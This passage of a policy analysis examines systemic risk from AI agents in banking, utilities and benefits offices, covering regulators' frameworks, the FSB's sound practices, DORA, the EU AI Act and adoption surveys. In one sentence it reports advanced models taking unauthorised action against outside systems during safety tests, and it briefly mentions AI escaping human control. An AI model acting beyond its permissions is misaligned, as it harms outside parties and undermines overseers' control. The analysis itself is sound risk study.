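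In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that adoption figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. A doctor who uses AI to transcribe dictated notes counts as a user but hasn't handed over any decisions, and malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from going much further. That is a fair reply about the average user, but systemic risk depends more on how large and well connected the least careful organisations are. A small water company that gives an agent full control endangers its own customers, but a bank that does the same while settling payments for other banks endangers everyone who pays through it, even if the other banks are careful.

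*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, disputes the claim that AI has to prove itself before it gets consequential work. It points out that the US armed forces already use AI widely, and that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to a leading model for all lawful purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded military AI, so these examples don't refute them, but do make it harder to accept their claim that gradual proof is a "fundamental feature" of how organisations adopt technology.

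The same essay objects that a single error by an AI system could be enough to make it dangerous. This is the more serious problem for infrastructure, because a company can profit by accepting a small risk of disaster. Suppose an agent saves a bank $10 million a year but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a failure that costs the country $50 billion. The expected harm is $50 million a year, five times the saving. But the bank can't lose more than it owns. If it owns $5 billion, its own expected loss is only $5 million a year, so it still gains by using the agent. Even if a court ordered the bank to pay for all the damage, its expected loss would be the same, because it would go bankrupt with most of the bill unpaid.

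Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. Their own history of steamboats and mines is about companies pushing losses onto outsiders, and they reply that regulators can set standards and inspect companies before anything goes wrong. They also admit that regulation works better in some fields than in others. It is fairly easy to assign blame for a transport accident, but researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

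Infrastructure probably has both obvious failures, such as blackouts, which someone will investigate, and failures that are harder to notice. For example, if forty banks' AI agents all become slightly too quick to hold poorer customers' payments, there may be no single event to investigate.

The AI Futures Project also accepts much of the engineering, but only for the early stages when AI is close to human ability. It doubts that ordinary controls will work against anything much more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor think these controls will work, but concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

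The two camps currently agree more than this suggests. In November 2025 they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which opposes giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, including government decision-making. They also accept that AI might still be unfit for high-assurance settings in 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise against what an office does when it lets an unmonitored agent suspend any number of claims, and their reasons for expecting accidents to stay small don't cover that case.

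### Who pays for recovery

In their 2026 essays, Kapoor and Narayanan write more about how badly prepared many organisations are. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers could justify restricting what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer investing in resilience, but they describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended and say that many will be "at real risk".

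They are writing about AI-assisted cyberattacks, not about an organisation's own AI agent going wrong. Some of their recommendations, such as paying experts to find software flaws, would do little about an accidental error. But an agency without enough staff to defend against an attack may also have too few to notice and undo a thousand mistaken decisions.

Kapoor and Narayanan say these defences are "not automatic" and call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the president can restrict a handful of AI companies without any of these. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks and said it must become central, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They value existing institutions as a source of stability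 but think those institutions need serious reform. In *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, the American research institute RAND (2026) also proposes resilience as the central goal of AI policy.

The claim that failures will be recoverable is therefore partly a prediction but mostly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor present their original essay as a description, a forecast and a recommendation. They forecast that organisations will keep their agents under control, mainly because it is in their interest, but not that they will also keep a working fallback and people who know how to use it. Their later essays give reasons to doubt that organisations will do this.

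Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience is attractive partly because it imposes no costs on AI companies. The costs fall instead on hospitals, utilities and public agencies, or on the taxpayers and customers who fund them. Suppose the benefits office can reinstate 200 claims a day because it keeps ten caseworkers, at $80,000 a year each, whom it no longer needs for routine work. They cost $800,000 a year and may go several years without an emergency, so a manager looking for savings would soon consider cutting them. If eight of them left, routine claims would still go out on time, but correcting an error that affected 1,000 claims would take five weeks instead of one.

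## The regulators' view: known risks made worse

Banks face the same temptation as the benefits office, because cash kept for a rush of withdrawals earns little in a quiet year, and if a bank runs out, much of the damage falls on other people. Financial regulators therefore set a minimum and check that banks hold it. These regulators have worked for decades on failures that spread beyond one firm, and most of them expect AI to make such failures more likely or larger without changing their nature. If they are right, governments mainly need to adjust existing rules and extend them to a few technology companies.

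*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed version of this view. It was written for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches over the financial system as a whole. The paper argues that economists already know where systemic risk in finance comes from, so they can list the sources and examine how AI affects each.

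### Five sources of systemic risk

| Source | What goes wrong | Familiar example | How AI could make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | A bank has lent out for years the money that its depositors can withdraw today | A bank run | Investors find a flaw in an AI tool they trusted and all rush to sell |
| Common exposure | One event hurts many firms at once | A wave of mortgage defaults | Firms that use the same model make the same bad bets |
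| Interconnectedness | One firm's failure causes losses at the firms it deals with | The insurer AIG in 2008, whose links to other firms were largely hidden | A few AI suppliers become hubs that most firms depend on |
| Lack of substitutes | Very few suppliers provide an essential service | The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which disabled millions of Windows computers | Firms can't switch quickly when their AI supplier fails |
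| Leverage | Firms that borrowed to invest have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further | A property boom that ends in forced sales | Similar models react to bad news faster and in the same way |

A common exposure works like a common cause, and a chain of firms that each owe money to the next can fail as a cascade. But the categories overlap. If forty banks depend on one supplier, Cecchetti and colleagues count that as both a common exposure and a form of interconnectedness, so we can't use their framework to determine whether one bank's failure would bring down another.

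Liquidity mismatches and leverage are financial problems, but the other three sources of risk apply equally well to a power grid or a welfare system. Cecchetti and colleagues also argue that if an AI system running the electricity grid or a phone network failed, the failure could stop payments and trading and quickly cause a financial crisis.

### Crossing the risks with features of AI

Cecchetti and colleagues then list eleven features of today's AI, including its speed, its tendency to invent facts and its dependence on past data. In a table, they mark which sources of risk each feature could create or make worse. For example, they connect the difficulty of monitoring AI with a lack of substitutes, because authorities may not discover that a service has no replacement until it fails.

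They link monitoring difficulty to all five sources. Developers may not fully understand their own systems, users may be unable to tell whether an agent is doing what they intended, and authorities may be unable to tell whether it complies with the rules. Concentration among suppliers is linked to four sources, as is model uniformity, the use of the same or similar models by many firms. Unsettled legal questions and the complexity of the models are each linked to only one.

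A shaded box means only that a connection exists. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a feature with two connections could be more dangerous than one with four. Their executive summary blurs this by listing the features "in order of importance". (The summary began as a draft by Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool, which the authors then edited extensively.)

The counts also depend on how the authors divide up the features. They give complexity its own row, with one connection, but they also say it contributes to the difficulty of monitoring, a separate row with five. Merging the two rows would produce a different ranking from the same facts.

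This method also can't discover a new kind of systemic failure, because its columns contain only the known kinds. Cecchetti and colleagues consider the possibilities that AI might later escape human control and that humans might come to rely on it completely, and they sort both into the same columns. If the agents on an electricity grid caused a blackout through private signals that engineers couldn't interpret, that failure would still fit in the table under interconnectedness. The table therefore supports the claim that AI could worsen known risks, but it isn't evidence against the claim that AI could cause new ones.

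Precedents are better evidence that AI makes known risks worse rather than creating new ones. Banks' risk assessments tended to move together before banks used AI agents, because financiers learn the same theories from the same textbooks and four companies supply more than half the market for financial risk-management software. High-speed trading programs have also caused sudden crashes, though prices recovered quickly and only a few institutions suffered. Cecchetti and colleagues worry that AI could extend that speed to parts of finance that used to react more slowly.

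### Whether existing tools are enough

Cecchetti and colleagues think that existing tools are "likely sufficient" to keep the financial system resilient, provided regulators recalibrate them. Banks might need more capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and more cash in case depositors withdraw money faster. Markets might need circuit breakers that cover more kinds of trading, although prices can become more volatile as they approach the limit that triggers them. Central banks might have to lend to a wider range of firms at shorter notice.

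Capital protects a bank even if regulators didn't predict what would go wrong. A well-capitalised bank can survive a $200 million loss whether a bad loan or an AI agent caused it. But capital can't restart a service. A bank whose agent has frozen wage payments may be solvent while its customers can't buy food. This is a serious limitation for infrastructure, where much of the harm comes from the service stopping.

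The paper seems to recognise this. Shortly after calling the tools likely sufficient, it says that concentrated suppliers, uniform models and more frequent cyberattacks may require "fundamental changes" to the rules for banks. Two of those three are among the features with the most connections in its table. Its optimistic assessment fits ordinary financial losses better than the failure of a shared supplier. The assessment is also based on developments up to autumn 2025, and the paper allows that later ones might call for an entirely new approach.

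Some of their proposals go beyond recalibration. They suggest making AI suppliers bear part of the cost when things go wrong, and requiring financial firms to show that they understand the AI they use. They want supervisors to hire specialists and develop their own AI, since a supervisor with only conventional tools will be "blind to emerging risks". But the EU authorities responsible for the stability of the whole financial system have no power over AI suppliers, which aren't financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU.

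### The Financial Stability Board's warnings

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In a 2024 analysis of AI, it identified four main weaknesses: reliance on a few suppliers, similar models making similar trades, cyberattacks, and models that firms can't properly check. The FSB judged that existing rules already dealt with many of these, but that authorities needed better information about how firms were using AI. In October 2025 it found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the risks, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

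By August 2026 the most urgent warning from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) was about cyberattacks. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the FSB's (2026) summary, his letter warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across whole markets. CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets* quotes him calling frontier AI "the most immediate concern from a financial stability perspective".

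A criminal using AI to attack a bank is a different problem from a bank's own agent going wrong, so the letter gives little direct support to the argument from weak governance. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* mentions something closer to an accident, in which advanced models took unauthorised action against outside systems during safety tests at several AI companies and a British government institute. But none of those models was deployed in a bank or a power company.

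The preparations Bailey recommended would help in either case. Firms should plan for disruption at many firms at once, or at a shared supplier, and be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines. They would need the same plans after a faulty update.

A real outage at a shared supplier followed on 20 October, when a Google Cloud failure in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, a banking app, as well as services at several other institutions. The FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech by the chair of the Single Resolution Board, an EU authority that deals with failing banks, describes the outage but doesn't connect it with AI. Still, a bank that ran its fraud checks on a model in the same data centre could have lost those too, no matter how carefully it had tested its agent.

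### Rules for financial firms

On 15 October 2026 the FSB published the final version of twelve non-binding "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. They cover board decisions, testing, human oversight, dependence on suppliers and much else. The FSB "strongly encourages" boards to refer to them, but its secretary general, John Schindler, called them a flexible toolkit rather than minimum standards. The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), had described them as a "menu".

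The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the draft. According to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, the FSB now advises firms to supervise higher-risk uses more closely and to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval.

How well the trigger works depends largely on what it measures. For agents that make payments, the June draft suggested human approval or a second authorisation above certain thresholds, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. A limit on the size of each payment would catch an agent that tried to move $5 million, but not one that wrongly held ten thousand wage payments of $2,000 each, worth $20 million in total. To catch the overnight update in the invented case, the bank would also need a trigger that counts the payments the agent has held since midnight.

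The final version also drops some of the draft's advice. In June the FSB suggested that firms could adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). This makes some sense, because an agent, like a clerk, needs an identity, limited access and a manager responsible for its work. But copies of an agent share the same flaws in a way that clerks don't.

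The final version warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a related warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts. A firm that checks an agent only when buying it would therefore miss these later changes.

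These practices don't match the August letter very closely. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the draft to deal with the risks of frontier models, though some of the practices would help. National guidance also has gaps. In April 2026, US banking regulators revised their guidance on the risks of using models but left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Response to Consultation*, comments sent to the FSB by Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

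### Rules for suppliers

The FSB's practices affect a supplier only through its customers. The EU and Britain have gone further and given financial regulators direct powers over some suppliers.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It lets European supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical to finance, inspect them and recommend changes. In November 2025 the supervisors named the first nineteen suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list did not include specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but many banks use AI models through cloud companies that were on it.

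A designated supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. For a company with sales of $100 billion a year, that is up to about $2.7 million a day, or about $500 million over six months. But the recommendations don't bind the supplier. If it ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. This threat is least credible against the most important suppliers, because cutting off one that most banks rely on would cause much of the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

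DORA covers suppliers' digital and data services, and supervisors deciding whether a supplier is critical must consider what its large-scale failure would do to financial services. Cecchetti and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they say that the law covers only cloud services and doesn't consider the systemic risks that suppliers create. Even so, DORA is mainly about keeping technology secure and running. In the invented case, the model ran all night without interruption and answered every request, but many of its answers were wrong.

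Britain's critical third parties regime gives the Bank of England and the other financial regulators similar powers, including to set requirements for suppliers and investigate them. The rules took effect in January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any.

### Rules outside finance

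The EU's AI Act applies across sectors. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, whose developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The high-risk list includes critical infrastructure but covers less of it than the name suggests, and the Act would treat the three agents in the invented case quite differently.

The benefits office's agent would count as high-risk, because the list includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. The bank's agent probably wouldn't, because the Act lists credit scoring but exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. The utility's agent probably wouldn't either, because for electricity, gas, heating and water the Act lists only "safety components". According to the preamble, these protect equipment or people but are not needed for the system to function, as with systems that monitor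 water pressure. An agent that disconnects customers is not a safety component, and one that balances supply and demand on the grid might not be either.

This supports Cecchetti and colleagues' complaint that the Act focuses on risks to individuals and so can't deal with most sources of systemic risk. But they overlook another part of the law. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from those models. The Act defines these risks broadly enough to include serious harm to public safety or to society as a whole. The duties apply whether a bank, a utility or a benefits office uses the model, but they don't make the developer responsible for how each customer sets up its agent.

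The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for its high-risk duties for most uses, including critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready.

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain and allied countries published joint guidance on AI agents. It advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to limit what agents can access. Following this advice would have reduced the damage in all three invented organisations, but the guidance creates no legal duties.

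| Rule | Who it applies to | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| FSB sound practices | Financial firms, voluntarily | Final since October 2026 |
| DORA | EU financial firms and designated suppliers | In force since January 2025, with nineteen suppliers designated that November |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | In force since January 2025, but with nobody designated a year later |
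| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Developers and users of listed systems | Originally due in August 2026, with a delay proposed in November 2025 |
| Joint cybersecurity guidance on agents | Any organisation, voluntarily | Published in May 2026 |

### Who is responsible for the total

Most of these rules cover how an organisation manages its own AI. In its comments on the FSB's draft, Better Markets objects that no single firm can see the gravest risks AI poses to financial stability, such as herding, shared suppliers and interactions between different firms' agents. AI Standards Lab's *Response to Consultation* similarly argues that even if each firm adopts AI sensibly and follows the rules, together they can create a risk to the whole sector that no firm's controls detect. One of its examples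 is a flawed model update that reaches hundreds of institutions at once. All twelve of the final practices are still for financial institutions and their boards to carry out.

The objection is right about some risks but too strong for others. If each firm limits its own errors, the total is limited too, without coordination, as with the daily caps on suspensions at the forty benefits offices. But a fallback that works for one firm may not work when many firms need it at once. Suppose forty banks have contracts with the same backup provider, which can serve only five at a time. Each bank's plan passes its own test because the other thirty-nine don't need the provider during the test. If all forty banks fail together, thirty-five have no fallback.

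Monitoring can have the same weakness. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* points out that the FSB's draft covers the danger of common models in trading but not in the controls meant to catch mistakes. For example, an agent might wrongly hold 1 payment in 100, while a second AI system that checks its work misses 1 in 10 mistakes. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, 1 payment in 1,000 is wrongly held unnoticed. If both systems run on the same model and share its flaw, the checker might miss nearly every mistake, and the figure would be close to 1 in 100.

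AI Standards Lab also objects to the recommendation that boards align AI with their firm's "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to take. A firm could then create as much risk for society as its managers found acceptable. The FSB does state in the draft that following the practices doesn't excuse a firm from local laws and regulations. That is a good answer only where those rules cover agents and limit the risk that a firm imposes on others.

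Regulators can fairly reply that they already look beyond single firms. DORA requires each financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts and report it to the authorities, who used the registers to choose the nineteen critical suppliers. An official with forty registers could notice that forty banks had named the same backup provider, which no bank could see from its own register. But a register of contracts can't show whether two suppliers' models tend to make the same mistakes, so someone has to test the models for that.

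Rehearsals could find some of what the registers miss. Britain's authorities and large financial firms already rehearse major disruptions together in an exercise called SIMEX, and the FSB's practices encourage firms to include AI scenarios in their tests and exercises. Better Markets wants sector-wide exercises of this kind and regular monitoring of how much the sector depends on each model and supplier. The Treasury Committee has also called for AI-specific stress tests. An exercise tests only the scenarios its designers think of, but a simple one in which a widely used model starts giving wrong answers would expose the overbooked backup provider within hours.

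Such registers and exercises mostly cover finance. In the invented case, a financial regulator could find out how many banks use the model, but it has no authority over the utility or the benefits office. An energy regulator that saw one utility in trouble might reasonably treat the problem as local. The AI Act's duties on developers come closest to covering all three organisations, but Reed and colleagues point out that a developer often doesn't know what its customers use the model for.

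Regulators also have good reasons not to write a detailed rule for every gap. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that regulating too early can hold back useful development, though regulating too late may mean losing control. Rules that discourage firms from using AI could also do harm. The FSB notes in its draft that a firm without AI may be less able to monitor risks such as fraud, and Better Markets agrees. A rule that made every bank check its agents in the same approved way could itself create a shared weakness.

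Better Markets is more worried that firms will choose from the FSB's list whichever practices they already follow. It wants a named senior person to be accountable for each high-risk use, and a new assessment whenever an AI system does something outside its documented purpose. It also wants the minimum level of oversight to depend on the risk of the use, not the size of the firm. The FSB's draft allows smaller and less connected firms to apply fewer of the practices. That is sensible for a small lender whose agent answers customers' questions, but less so for a small company whose agent processes payments for fifty banks.

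The objections to detailed rules apply less to a duty to report. Suppose banks, utilities and benefits offices had to tell a public body which model runs each essential function and which fallback they would use if it failed. They could still design their agents as they liked, and the public body could see whether three sectors depended on one model or forty banks had booked the same backup. The public body would have to guard the list, because an attacker would find it just as useful.

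## How much control AI agents now have

A list of which model runs each essential function would still leave out what each organisation lets its model do. An AI system that only gives advice can't stop a payment system by itself, however many banks use it, because nothing happens until a person acts. The argument that agents could bring down an infrastructure therefore depends on how much control they have, which rises in four steps:

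1. The system advises. It flags a payment as suspicious, and a clerk decides whether to hold it.
2. The system acts after approval. It prepares the hold and carries it out once a clerk agrees.
3. The system acts within limits. It holds up to fifty small payments a day by itself and passes the rest to a clerk.
4. The system acts without case-by-case review. It decides on every payment, and staff look only at samples and totals.

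If an overnight update made the system treat every payment as fraud, a clerk at step 1 or 2 would probably notice after a few absurd cases. At step 3, the system would wrongly hold fifty payments before the limit stopped it. At step 4, it could hold every payment the bank handles until someone looked at the totals.

These steps describe formal authority, which can differ from actual control. A clerk who has to approve 400 holds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and may start approving them unread. The bank would then report step 2 but operate closer to step 4. The Mills Review, carried out for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses a similar scale. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* describes that scale as a shift in people's role from "operators" to "observers".

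### Deployments so far

The finance rows below come from a joint Bank of England and FCA survey, reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The two British government examples come from Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*.

| Sector | What the system does | Step | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Recommends decisions to staff | 1 | 80% of 105 UK firms |
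| Finance | Needs approval for certain actions | 2 for those actions, 3 for others | 22% of the same firms |
| Finance | Acts within fixed rules | 3 | 46% |
| Finance | Starts and completes actions with little human involvement | 4 | 2% |
| Government | Looks for hidden charges in online prices for the UK competition authority | 1 | In use |
| Government | Helps UK officials with office work (Microsoft's Copilot) | 1 | Trial with 20,000 staff |
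| Government | Runs half the public sector in the United Arab Emirates | Unclear | Announced plan |
| Supply chains | Negotiates terms with some of Walmart's suppliers | 3 | In use after a trial in 2021 |
| Power | Forecasts demand and the output of wind and solar farms | 1 | In wide use |

The finance figures overlap because a firm can have several kinds of agent. The survey's 80% overstates the use of agents because it includes systems that only recommend decisions, which aren't strictly agents. The 46% of firms whose agents act within fixed rules is a more informative figure. The 2% whose agents have broad autonomy is only about two firms.

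Most of these agents do fairly low-risk work. Office productivity and coding agents were the most common, and 16% of firms used agents to communicate automatically with customers. No more than 9% used agents to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Financial firms do let older rule-based programs trade without approval, so they are cautious about handing over judgment rather than about automation in general.

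### The Bank of England's finding

In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system as a whole, reported little evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says few firms seemed to use it for core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting or trading. One key reason was that firms found advanced AI too hard to interpret and predict, so they judged that the risks of giving it more important work outweighed the benefits.

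Narayanan and Kapoor expect this restraint from organisations. But it depends on a calculation that better technology could change, and the committee thought adoption might then accelerate significantly. The committee also worried that firms' calculations would leave out harm to others, such as more payment fraud or markets more prone to sharp movements.

In November the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Its warnings had grown stronger, though. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups. In June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, had predicted a quick move to a more autonomous financial system. Her *Agents of change* lists agents that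 transact for consumers and merchants, and others that devise and carry out trading strategies.

### Why surveys disagree

Surveys of finance firms produce very different totals. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% were using agentic AI, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Most of these firms were still experimenting. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports that only about 21% of all firms had moved beyond the pilot stage, and says most of those are probably financial technology companies.

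Even firms "beyond the pilot stage" may be using AI agents only in limited ways. CCAF's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 53% of firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet these firms reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. That budget might not pay for one experienced engineer, so many of these firms are probably using agents built into software they bought. Four of the five most common uses of AI were in the back office.

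Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their licensed affiliates and found that 30% of firms had adopted agents, including for some trading-related work (HK01, *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查：30%機構已採用 95%料加快應用*, 2026). Another survey in Hong Kong found 13% (Zhou, *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*, 2026). The regulator's focus on large institutions may explain some of the gap.

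The survey results appear to differ most on autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of finance firms had deployed agents and 93% of those had given them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in the British survey. But if the Alliance counted any agent that can act within fixed rules, its figure is better compared with the British survey's 46%, and the gap is modest.

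Comparisons over time are also difficult. In the Bank and the FCA's 2024 survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The 2026 figure for full autonomy is also 2%, but the two can't be compared because the 2024 figure is a share of AI uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. If a hundred firms each had fifty AI uses and one of the fifty was fully autonomous, 2% of uses would be fully autonomous, but 100% of firms would have a fully autonomous use.

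### Government, supply chains and power

The United Arab Emirates' plan would go much further than anything in the British survey, but its importance depends on what "half" and "run" mean. Half of all services by number could be mostly parking permits and changes of address, where a failure would be a nuisance. But if agents decided on benefits and business licences without review, a bad update could stop much of the government's work in a day. An agent that drafts decisions for officials to sign might also count as running a service. The plan is good evidence of what the government wants, but how much control agents have will be unclear until the government reports which decisions they make alone.

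The British systems in the table are working, but they have little authority. The competition authority's agents look for suspicious prices that may involve drip pricing, in which a seller adds charges late in a purchase, but they don't penalise anyone when they find one. The officials who tried Copilot reported saving 26 minutes a day each. If either system failed, staff would lose time but public services would continue.

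Software has had authority in supply chains for much longer. Shops have used rule-based programs for decades to reorder goods when stock runs low. Walmart's negotiating software goes further by bargaining with suppliers over terms such as payment dates, within limits that the company's buyers set. Even so, a poor deal costs Walmart money but doesn't empty its shelves. An agent that decided how much food to order or where to send lorries could do more harm to the public, particularly if several large retailers used the same one.

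Power grids are already highly automated, but mostly with older technology. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and control software adjusts power stations every few seconds to balance supply and demand. Both follow rules written by engineers, and neither is an AI agent. AI's main role is forecasting, but a bad forecast could still lead operators to schedule too little generation.

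In North America, reliability standards require the people who run the high-voltage grid in real time to be certified. This requirement keeps a qualified person on duty but doesn't determine how much of the work software may do. In the fictional cascade of 2028, utilities let agents order rolling blackouts, but there is little public evidence that any utility does so. The utility in the invented case is more realistic because its agent manages customer accounts. The high-voltage grid standards don't cover billing, even though an agent's mistake there could leave a household without power.

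### What a firm may not know it has delegated

A survey can only record what a firm knows about its own systems, and firms increasingly buy their AI from outside suppliers. These suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British finance firms rated as highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. A supplier can add an agent to a product that only gave advice when the firm approved it. Members of the AI Consortium, a group of regulators and firms set up by the Bank of England and the FCA, discussed how little control firms have over suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

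Staff may also use agents without permission. An employee who shares their login with an agent gives it access to everything the login can reach, so a clerk who can release payments could create a step 4 agent in an afternoon. The employer would report in good faith that it had no such agent. Nobody has a good count of these cases. A bank that requires two people to release a payment would limit the damage such an agent could do.

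A bank can also depend on agents that belong to another company. If its cloud supplier uses an agent to configure servers, a mistake by that agent could stop the bank's payments, even if the bank itself lets no agent near them. Suppliers' failures regularly reach banks, with or without AI. *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, describes European Central Bank data in which about a fifth of major incidents at banks between early 2025 and autumn 2026 began with outside suppliers.

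Customers have agents too, and the Financial Policy Committee is concerned that widespread use of autonomous systems could make deposits move faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. Millions of savers' agents could have this effect even if every bank kept its own agents at step 1. Some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, and the FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

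### Is adoption slow where it matters?

The evidence from finance supports Narayanan and Kapoor fairly well on the present level of adoption. Few firms let agents trade, pay or approve customer outcomes, and few expect to within a year. But their claim is about the speed of adoption, which a single survey can't measure. The share of firms using any kind of AI rose from 75% to 86% between 2024 and 2026, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and the questions changed, and that the results describe only the firms that took part.

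Other evidence suggests faster change. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) reports that agents made up 31% of the new AI uses announced by 50 large banks in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15% in the previous quarter. Banks like to announce things that sound advanced, so the increase may partly reflect fashion. An announcement also rarely makes clear how much authority an agent has. The newsletter AI Pulse Daily Brief (2026) reports that the Dutch bank ING has mortgage agents in early production in the Netherlands and Germany, but these agents could be checking documents or granting loans.

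A count of firms also doesn't show how much each one matters. The ten largest users of AI in the British survey had 62% of all the systems that firms rated as highly important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The 2% would be reassuring if the two firms with broadly autonomous agents were small investment managers, but much less so if one of them cleared payments for other banks.

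The line between consequential and routine tasks is also less clear than in the survey's categories. A coding agent that never sends a payment could still stop all payments by making a mistake in the payment software. That risk depends on whether a person tests and approves the change before it goes live. Step 3 or 4 authority over software updates is therefore at least as important as authority over individual payments, and firms are already more comfortable using agents for code than for payments.

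### Does delegation outrun oversight?

For the most important decisions, the British results don't support the expectation, held by proponents of the systemic-risk argument, that organisations will delegate faster than they learn to supervise. In some firms, oversight limits delegation. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) notes that risk teams at regulated firms remain cautious about AI, which may delay its deployment. Participants disagreed about whether that much caution was desirable.

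Supervision looks weaker once a system is running. In the same survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies or principles, but only about half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews. While 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, only 24% did for outside systems. For the most important outside systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

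These figures cover AI in general, so they don't show how well firms monitor their agents. 46% of firms let agents act within fixed rules, and about half don't monitor their AI continuously, so the share doing both could be anything from almost none to 46%. If the two were unrelated, it would be about 23%, or 24 of the 105 firms. The regulators could find the actual share by comparing each firm's answers to the two questions. That share would test the claim better than either figure alone.

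Giving agents more authority will probably make this harder. Breeden thinks relying on a person to check all of an agent's actions is "unlikely to be realistic", and participants in the Bank's roundtables wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. Firms that already monitor closely could move from step 2 to step 3 without losing much control. For the half that don't, a clerk's approval of each action may be the main safeguard, and step 3 would remove it for every case within the limits. The FCA has said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Those reports should eventually show how often agents make mistakes that someone catches in time.

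## Whether systems built on the same models fail together

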